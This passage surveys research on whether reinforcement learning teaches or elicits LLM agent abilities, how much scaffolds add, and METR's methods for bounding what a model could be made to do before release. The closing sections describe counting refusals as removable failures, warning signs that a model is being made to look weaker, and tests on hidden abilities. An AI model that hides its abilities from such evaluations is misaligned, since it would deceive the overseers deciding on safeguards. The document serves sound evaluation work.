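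In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) add a limit on tool use to pass@k. PASS@$(k,T)$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool at most $T$ times. They estimate it with the pass@k formula, counting successes separately for each value of $T$.

Their experiment used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a tool that searches ten paragraphs, two of which contain the needed facts. They trained two versions of the model on the same 200 questions. One was trained to imitate trajectories that the researchers had assembled from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs were relevant. The other was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and was rewarded only for exactly correct answers. On a single processor, imitation training took about 12 minutes and reinforcement learning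 took about 55 hours.

The test had three groups of 100 questions. For chained questions, the model needs the result of one search to write the next, as in the film director example. Comparison questions need two separate searches. The mathematics problems came without the search tool, and neither version had trained on them. The table shows how many questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where the tool was available.

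| Questions | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Chained | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the chained questions, the pattern was the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. With one attempt, the starting model scored slightly higher than the reinforcement-trained one, at 36.3 against 33.5 percent. The trained model caught up at about four attempts and was four percentage points ahead at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new abilities when a task requires several dependent steps.

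A gain of four questions out of 100 is weak support for that conclusion. The trained model solved five chained questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. If each change were equally likely to go either way, six changes would favour the trained model by at least 5 to 1 about 11 percent of the time. A checkpoint from 150 updates earlier solved 78 questions, one more than the starting model. A variant with an extra reward for exploring also solved 78, gaining four questions and losing three, although a technical fault had cut its training short. The mathematics results give some idea of the noise, since the imitation-trained model solved five more problems than before even though its training included no mathematics.

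The evidence for the comparison with imitation is stronger. Nine chained questions were solvable only for the reinforcement-trained model and one only for the imitation-trained model, a split that chance would produce in that direction about 1 percent of the time. But half of the eight-question difference comes from imitation making the model worse. The example trajectories all followed a fixed template. After training on them, the model used an average of 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same searches makes additional attempts less useful. The result shows that imitating narrow examples can make a model lose some of its abilities, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds new ones.

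Guessing also affects these counts. Without the search tool, the imitation-trained model still solved 67 of the comparison questions at least once in 64 attempts. Many such questions name both possible answers, so the model could have guessed between them.

The analysis of what changed fits the extraction view better than the headline does. The trained model's searches were mostly ones that the starting model was also likely to make, and neither model benefited much from more than two searches. In the five newly solved questions, the starting model had found the first paragraph but hadn't used it to make the right second search. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a reweighting of existing strategies, and say that this can extend what an agent solves only if the starting model already has those strategies, even if it rarely uses them. They formally define a new ability, though, as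 one that the starting model wouldn't show in any number of attempts, and 64 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 4.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The starting model had also already been through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore can't separate what pretraining supplied from what earlier post-training added.

### Changing only a few parameters

Another way to test for a latent ability is to limit how much training can change the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, published in 2025, Donoway and colleagues trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and left all the others fixed. They then measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning this recovered. If $S_0$ is the pretrained model's score, $S_m$ its score after training $m$ parameters and $S_{\text{full}}$ its score after training all of them,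 the share recovered is

$$\frac{S_m-S_0}{S_{\text{full}}-S_0}$$

For example, if the pretrained model scores 20 percent and full fine-tuning raises this to 80, a score of 50 recovers half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This held across model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

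At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text, which is too little to hold a course in arithmetic or a list of scientific facts. Nearly everything the model needed must therefore have been in the parameters that stayed fixed, and the training must have mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

"Up to half" describes the best cases, and some of that half may come only from learning the expected answer format. The result is also measured against full fine-tuning on the same task, so it doesn't show that training 100 parameters could unlock a task on which full fine-tuning fails. The figures are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, because a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. For the same reason, a failure with 100 random parameters wouldn't prove that an ability is absent.

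Whether a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability also depends on the model's size. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such solutions. All three models were trained on the same examples, so the difference must come from what the larger model could already do or how easily it learned.

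### Counting the information absorbed

Donoway and colleagues' 2026 paper measures how much information a model takes in from its training examples. The method treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/16, sending that label with a code based on the model's predictions takes 4 bits. It takes 1 bit if the probability is 1/2 and no bits if the model is certain.

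Imagine that Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model. Alice sends the first answer in the model's code, both train their copies on it, and she sends the next one in the code of the updated model. The answers get cheaper as the model learns. Excess description length, or EDL, is the total number of bits Alice sends minus the number she would need for the same quantity of new answers once training is finished:

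$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to send label $y_i$ for question $x_i$ before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits needed per label on new questions with the finished model. Suppose five labels take 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits to send, and new labels take 1 bit each with the finished model. Alice sends 9 bits, of which 5 would still be needed after training, so the model has absorbed 4 bits that help it with new questions.

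If the ability is latent, most of the useful information comes from the first few examples. If we use the number of bits needed to encode the next label as a rough guide to performance on new questions, the model in this example has absorbed 2 bits per example after one label but only 0.8 after five. A model that has to learn the task from scratch might instead need 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 bits for the first five labels, and again 1 bit for the next. It would have absorbed nothing after two examples and 2.4 bits per example after five. EDL per example therefore falls steadily when training elicits an ability, but can rise for a while when training teaches one.

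Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In experiments of this kind, *Bits That Count* found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. Often a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of what a model could do. One example can be so effective because it shows which of several familiar tasks the user wants. Without one, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2".

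The most persuasive evidence comes from changing what the model could already do. After the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a task that had shown the pattern of teaching began to show that of elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels at random, leaving nothing useful to learn, EDL fell to almost zero, as expected.

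EDL depends on the training algorithm, so two models can be compared only if they are trained the same way. The theory so far covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it can't yet settle the dispute over Yue and colleagues' result. Learning the answer format can also produce a burst of absorbed information at the start of training, and Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

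Another problem, especially for dangerous abilities, is that EDL averages over all the test questions, so a skill that helps with only a few of them barely changes it. If training saves 3 bits on 1 percent of the questions, the average gain is 0.03 bits per question, even if those are the questions a safety tester cares about. A low EDL can also mean that the training failed, so it has to be read alongside the change in performance.

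### Where elicitation shades into teaching

There may be no sharp boundary between bringing out an ability and teaching it. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts on average, it needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of success. The model already has the ability in principle, but using it would take an automatic way to check answers and a great deal of computing power. A pass@256 test would almost certainly miss the ability before training. If training then raised the success rate to 50 percent, the ability would appear to be new.

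Long tasks make such cases common. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and the model chooses each one correctly 20 percent of the time. The repair then succeeds about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90 percent, the repair succeeds 35 percent of the time. The model could already get each step right some of the time, so one could say that the training taught it nothing. But no realistic number of attempts would have produced the repair before training. For agents, the two views can therefore describe the same change, depending on whether one considers the individual steps or the finished task.

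Whether an ability counts as latent also depends on the model's earlier training. Once a model has had the multiplication lessons, the same later training counts as elicitation instead of teaching. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was pretrained on, so they can't easily tell whether a strategy is new or was just rare in the pretraining text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* avoids this problem by controlling the pretraining as well, so the researchers can trace a later strategy back to simpler operations the model had already learned.

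Most of these experiments also used short training runs and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities that their experiments didn't find. Developers now do both on a very large scale, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to the limits of today's leading agents.

For someone assessing the risk of misuse, how much work it takes to give a model an ability matters more than whether training taught the ability or brought it out. Teaching usually takes more work than elicitation, but a stronger model can greatly reduce that work by writing the examples. Cai and colleagues used only about 60 teacher solutions for each model, together with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the gains they report hold up, anyone who can collect a few dozen good solutions from a larger model and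 pay for the training may be able to give a small model an ability it lacks.

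## How much training and scaffolding each add

A developer who wants a more capable agent can spend money on further training or on a better scaffold. The gains are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different benchmarks, and ten extra points in school mathematics may be a smaller improvement than ten in software repair. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests measuring each gain by the amount of extra pretraining that would have raised the score equally.

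### Gains measured in compute

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with compute $C$, and a later improvement raises its score on a benchmark to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the compute needed to reach $p^*$ by pretraining alone. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raises the score on this benchmark as much as pretraining with five times the compute would.

One of the examples in the paper is Toolformer, a model with about six billion parameters that Schick and colleagues fine-tuned to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. Its pretraining had taken about $1.5\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. After the fine-tuning, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's pretraining took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations, so the gain is at least

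$$\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}} \approx 21$$

This is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, and matching Toolformer would have taken even more pretraining. The fine-tuning used about $10^{19}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the original training. The model hardly improved on translation even though it could call a translation program, so the gain there was close to 1.

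The table gives some of the other estimates. The last column compares the compute used per answer with what the unimproved model would use.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the best | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
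| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 in programming | none | 80 times |
| InstructGPT (example answers and RLHF) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The one-time training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, although fine-tuning on a large set of cleaned-up scientific papers cost about 10 percent.

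The largest gains are the least reliable. InstructGPT's figure measures how often people preferred its answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it to improve. A gain can also look enormous because extra pretraining hardly helps. LATS, which explores a branching tree of attempts, scored 39 points above a simple ReAct loop on questions that require combining facts from several documents. GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 on the same questions, with an estimated ten times the compute. If scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, the gain from LATS is $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If GPT-4 had been only 5 points ahead, the same 39 points would have counted as a gain of about 60 million. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate of 400 very uncertain because it rests on two models.

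The unit also leaves out people's time. Training one model to check mathematical reasoning took only about 0.001 percent of pretraining compute, but it required 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, which is more than 1,100 hours of work at five seconds each. For many scaffolds, the gain is undefined because a bare model can't do the task at all. No amount of pretraining would let GPT-4 operate a chemistry robot without a program to pass on its commands.

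### Training and scaffolding GPT-4

Davidson and colleagues relied on results other researchers had published. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran its own experiment on versions of GPT-4, partly to work out how large a safety margin pre-release tests should include. The 195 tasks included repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with web access.

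The base version of GPT-4 completed 5 percent of the tasks in a simple scaffold, with an example of an agent at work in its prompt. The tuned version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30 percent in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step and a second model pick the best. The score rose to 38 percent. These changes weren't purely scaffolding, because METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings.

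The rise from 5 to 30 percent is far outside the margins of error, but the rise from 30 to 38 is not statistically significant. The 30 and 38 percent scores each have a margin of error of about 6 points. If those errors were independent, the true gain from the better scaffold could be from about zero to 16 points.

OpenAI's tuning added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to pretrain, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, the tuning had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 on these tasks. If each tenfold increase in compute also adds the same number of points, METR's 8-point gain would equal about a doubling of compute. These conversions are very rough, but they show how much more OpenAI's tuning added than METR's changes.

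The 5 percent may be too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and Qin and colleagues later found that a prompt's layout alone can greatly change how many tasks a base model solves. Their base model's pretraining data probably contained more agent-like text than GPT-4's, so their result is limited evidence about GPT-4. METR also included some kinds of task only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength.

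Other limitations suggest that the gain from METR's own work could be larger. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. It also never ran the base model in its best scaffold. The 8 points are therefore what a better scaffold added to a model that could already act as an agent, and the experiment can't show how much the same scaffold would have added without OpenAI's training.

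Changing the scaffold lowered scores more easily than it raised them. AutoGPT and a ReAct agent from LangChain, a popular programming library, both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same version of GPT-4. The ReAct agent did very poorly until METR made it shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long.

### Commercial scaffolds and time horizons

In February 2026, METR tested whether companies' own coding scaffolds would outperform the general ones it normally uses. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve has the form

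$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a time horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$, for example, an agent completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which generates and rates several possible actions at each step. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so the results favor neither scaffold. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5 percent, so Triframe looks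 slightly better for GPT-5, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR compared Claude Code and Codex each with whichever of its own two scaffolds probably suited the model better. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. The tasks also suited METR's scaffolds because the agent had to work without any human help, whereas people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user.

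A lack of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the original limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. The choice of model might matter more, because METR used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had tuned for programming. The METR researcher doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon in Codex. The improvement could still be large, so the experiment is better evidence about Codex with GPT-5 than about the best that OpenAI's model and scaffold could do together.

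### Larger differences on general tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models answered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that wrote a full plan before acting.

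On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 percent of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These figures leave out runs that failed because the evaluation software couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's servers, which happened mostly with the two scaffolds that have a planner. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true gap depends on how many of them would otherwise have succeeded. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold on Level 2, in percentage points.

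| Model | Errored runs counted as failures | Runs with the software fault left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Some of each gap between the best and worst scores comes from chance. Three identical scaffolds with a true success rate of 80 percent would still differ by about 4 points on average over this many attempts. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may therefore mean very little, but the Claude and Gemini gaps are too large for chance alone to explain.

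The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two scaffolds with a planner had a web search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, which combined both levels, those two scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount. The benefit could come from the planning or the tools, and the experiment can't separate them.

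To limit costs, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length can plan and check its own work, so a separate planner or rater may add less when reasoning is on, as it is for most people. When errored runs count as failures, the largest gap in the study is Haiku's 23 points on Level 1. That gap comes from a scaffold that made Haiku write a full plan first, which lowered its score to 22.6 percent.

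### The same accuracy at very different prices

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on a range of benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they compared a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, with one designed for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialized scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold could cut costs by as much as two years of progress would.

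Cost and benchmark together explained about 52 percent of the variance in scores. Adding which scaffold was used to the analysis improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. But stronger models usually cost more, so holding cost constant removes part of the difference between models.

The results also all compare scaffolds with a single general-purpose one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would look "amazing" next to a baseline that had no tools. Some models did worse in a specialized scaffold than in the general-purpose one, and the specialized scaffolds may fit their benchmarks so closely that their advantage would disappear on other work.

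Other comparisons also find much larger differences in cost than in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, with two recent models, token costs differed 40-fold between coding scaffolds, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public collection of evaluation results, includes a case where the cheaper scaffold also scored higher. On the CocoaBench benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1 percent in Codex at about $0.70 a task, and 36.6 percent in the Cocoa Agent scaffold at about $2.30.

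### Good coding scaffolds compared

Accuracy on programming tasks varies much less between well-built scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

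The choice of scaffold hardly affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Despite similar scores across scaffolds, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold.

In this experiment, the model explained about nine times as much of the variance in success as the scaffold did, the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because the share of variance that a scaffold explains depends on which scaffolds and models the researchers include. All three scaffolds here are capable general-purpose coding tools, while the leaderboard analysis compared specialized scaffolds with a general one that often did badly. Dan and colleagues also didn't hold cost constant.

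*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) supports the finding about good scaffolds. Four models worked through 58 chains of programming requests in the coding scaffolds Codex, Pi and a version of OpenHands. None of these scaffolds did better than mini-SWE-agent with any model, and in five of the twelve comparisons they did clearly worse.

A small scaffold also did best with a model that its developer had tried to prepare for many scaffolds. DeepSeek (2026) ran its V4.1-Flash model in eight configurations with the same tasks and settings. Scores ranged from 65.5 to 74.2 percent on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and from 84.1 to 90.6 percent on Terminal-Bench. The top two configurations on both benchmarks gave the model a single command-line tool. One was a minimal version of DeepSeek's own scaffold, which scored 72.6 percent on DeepSWE. The version with 26 tools scored 70.5 percent.

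DeepSeek describes the model as robust to changes of scaffold, which seems fair for practical use, but a difference of 8.7 points is enough to change its rank on a leaderboard. Its score of 74.2 percent put it just ahead of Claude Opus 5's reported 74.0, but its score in OpenCode would have put it behind Kimi K3's 67.5. Raising the model's reasoning effort from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek's scale made about as much difference, increasing its DeepSWE score from 66.0 to 74.2 percent.

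Good scaffolds may matter less in programming than elsewhere because a command line already lets a model read files, edit them and run tests. Extra tools mostly offer other ways to do the same things. By contrast, a GAIA question may depend on a web page that the model can't reach or read without the right tool.

Many of the larger differences come from a fault that someone could fix. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on SWE-bench often save their changes to the project's history before submitting, which leaves the grader with an empty repair. Adding a single check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2 percent. Reading the failed runs can be a cheap way to find such faults. By contrast, designing one agent with ADAS, an earlier method that tries many scaffolds and judges them only by their scores, cost about $500, even with just 20 sample tasks.

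The total gain from a lot of effort can still be large. Starace cites an estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot. Most of the newer comparisons start from scaffolds that already include much of what people learned in that period, so they measure only the remaining gain.

Very long projects are the main exception in programming. DeepSeek compared a single agent with a team of agents working together on the same project. On ProgramBench, a test in which agents write whole programs, the two were almost level after one hour, at 12.8 and 13.6 percent. After eight hours the team had reached 30.0 percent and the single agent 20.4. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It had trained the model to work in such teams, and it compared the team and the single agent by elapsed time, so the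 team could use more compute in the same time. The team's advantage therefore comes from training, scaffolding and extra compute together.

### Scaffolds matched to a model

Li and colleagues found a much larger benefit from Anthropic's scaffold than METR did. They ran six models on ten of AgencyBench's long projects, using their own scaffold and Anthropic's and OpenAI's toolkits for building agents. The table gives the average scores.

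| Model | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in the toolkit from its developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.2 also did best in its developer's toolkit, but by only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that companies fit their models and scaffolds to each other. This is plausible because developers train models inside particular scaffolds. But two Chinese models also improved by 8.6 and 10.6 points in Anthropic's toolkit. Li and colleagues suggest that these models' developers may have trained them for that toolkit, although it may simply be a better scaffold for these projects.

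METR tested the same Claude model and found no benefit from Claude Code, which is closely related to this toolkit. But the tasks were different. In AgencyBench, a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has missed and lets it try again, which is closer to how people use Claude Code. Ten projects are also too few for a precise comparison. The 20-point gain is large enough to take seriously, but a scaffold that fits the model clearly doesn't help equally on all kinds of work.

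A close fit between model and scaffold is an advantage for a company that sells both, but it means no single scaffold is neutral for comparing models. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that any two models had only about a 58 percent chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. Rankings were mostly stable on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming.

### The same score from different tasks

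*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a model can solve different tasks with different scaffolds even when neither scaffold is better overall. How closely model rankings matched across scaffolds depended heavily on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing scientific results. These estimates are imprecise, and the web browsing figure could be anywhere between almost zero and 0.58.

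In the detailed results of Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in mini-SWE-agent that it failed in Pi, and 21 in Pi that it failed in mini-SWE-agent. It solved 635 of the 642 tasks in at least one of the two scaffolds, compared with 620 in Pi alone. But it had only one attempt at each task in each scaffold, and a second attempt in the same scaffold would also have solved some new ones. About 65 percent of the variance in success came from differences between runs that the task, model and scaffold did not explain.

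*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured run-to-run noise in a small test with 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score by up to 0.267, equivalent to four tasks. But when the researchers reran one Claude Sonnet configuration unchanged, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Showing that a scaffold lets a model solve particular tasks therefore requires repeated runs with each scaffold.

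### Whether scaffolds matter less for better models

Published coding scores suggest that the benefit of a better scaffold has shrunk. Guo and colleagues collected results from different teams and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Some narrowing is inevitable near the top of a scale, but the benefit also shrank when measured by the odds of success. Going from the worst to the best scaffold multiplied those odds by about 2.3 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer ones. The 1.3 figure may be too high because it combines two models.

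The likely explanation is that developers now train models to plan, use tools and check their work, so a scaffold that prompts them to do so adds less. Davidson and colleagues had already found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some newer models less than it had helped the models in the original experiments.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and the results only partly supported this. Without the runs affected by the software fault, the gaps on the easier questions were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted, but on the harder questions they were 26, 22 and 28. With errored runs counted as failures, Sonnet had the smallest gap at both levels. The comparison is also between larger and smaller models available at the same time, so it may not show how the effect changes from year to year.

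A difference of a few points can also understate a scaffold's effect when a model has nearly solved a benchmark. In Dan and colleagues' results, Inkling scored 7.5 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, which corresponds to 2.1 times the odds of success. Kimi K3's difference was 1.7 points, which corresponds to 1.8 times the odds, although it is only just statistically significant. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved can't show how much a scaffold would help them on harder work.

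The leaderboard data can't settle the matter because, as Gundlach and colleagues say, it covers too little time to show a trend. In one case, though, an older scaffold seems to have lowered a newer model's score. With the scaffold built for CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 percent on the benchmark and the later Opus 4.5 only 42.2 percent, according to *Every Eval Ever*. Claude models did exceptionally well on the same benchmark in Claude Code. A tester who kept the old scaffold to keep scores comparable would have concluded that the newer model was worse.

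## Estimating before release what a model could be made to do

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If an agent completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, someone with a better scaffold or a few dozen example trajectories may get the same model to complete 50 percent. To decide whether to release a model, developers need an upper bound on what people could get it to do.

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete 60 percent of those tasks. If the model scores 65 percent, it needs them even if the test was crude, provided it hadn't memorized the answers. If it scores 30 percent, the developer can't conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary without showing that no plausible improvement would add another 30 points.

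A developer can avoid this problem by acting as if the worst case were true. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That conclusion doesn't require proof that Astra has those capabilities. But a developer that assumed the worst whenever it lacked proof of safety would have to treat almost every strong model as dangerous, so testers look for ways to estimate the upper bound of a model's abilities more closely.

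### Sorting an agent's failures

METR wrote guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the tester having to do all of it. The guidelines are based on the idea that some failures are much easier to fix than others.

The tester starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, then giving it the best available scaffold. The scaffold includes at least a command line, room to reason and a way to handle long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester uses the one that scores highest.

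The tester then runs the agent on a development set (practice tasks kept separate from the final test) and reads the failed attempts. METR sorts the causes of failure into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
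| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or leave it after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set |

A tradeoff is easy to fix for any particular task, but the fix may do harm on other tasks. For example, telling the agent to hurry would help it finish some tasks but make it careless on others. The rule against changing test files that helped Claude Haiku 4.5 so much in C++ probably involves a tradeoff too, since on other projects a programmer would want the agent to add tests.

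Refusals count as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning usually removes them. More generally, METR treats a bad habit as spurious if the model consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct it. For example, an agent that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are has a spurious problem, but the problem is real if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use.

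The tester keeps improving the agent on the development set until they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or until they have fixed the five most important kinds and new ones keep appearing. The agent attempts the test set only after that.

The estimate can depend heavily on how evaluators count failures. If 20 of 50 test attempts succeed, 10 end in refusals, 5 run out of tokens and 15 fail through bad reasoning, the raw score is 40 percent. Counting the refusals as successes raises it to 60 percent, and also counting the attempts that ran out of tokens raises it to 70 percent. These higher figures are probably too high, because some of the agents that refused would otherwise have failed through bad reasoning. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the agents that neither refused nor ran out of tokens, they would have added only about 11 points to the raw score. Rerunning the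 tasks with a model that doesn't refuse would give a better estimate, but overestimating what a model can do is safer than underestimating it.

METR also lists warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. Decisions to exclude or repeat attempts should never lower the total score, and if they do, someone may be trying to make the model look weaker. Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one.

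METR described all this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet done a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. The treatment of real failures looks like the weakest part. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that a little training can sometimes fix failures that look real, and a tester who counts those failures against the model would miss this.

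### Tests on models with a hidden ability

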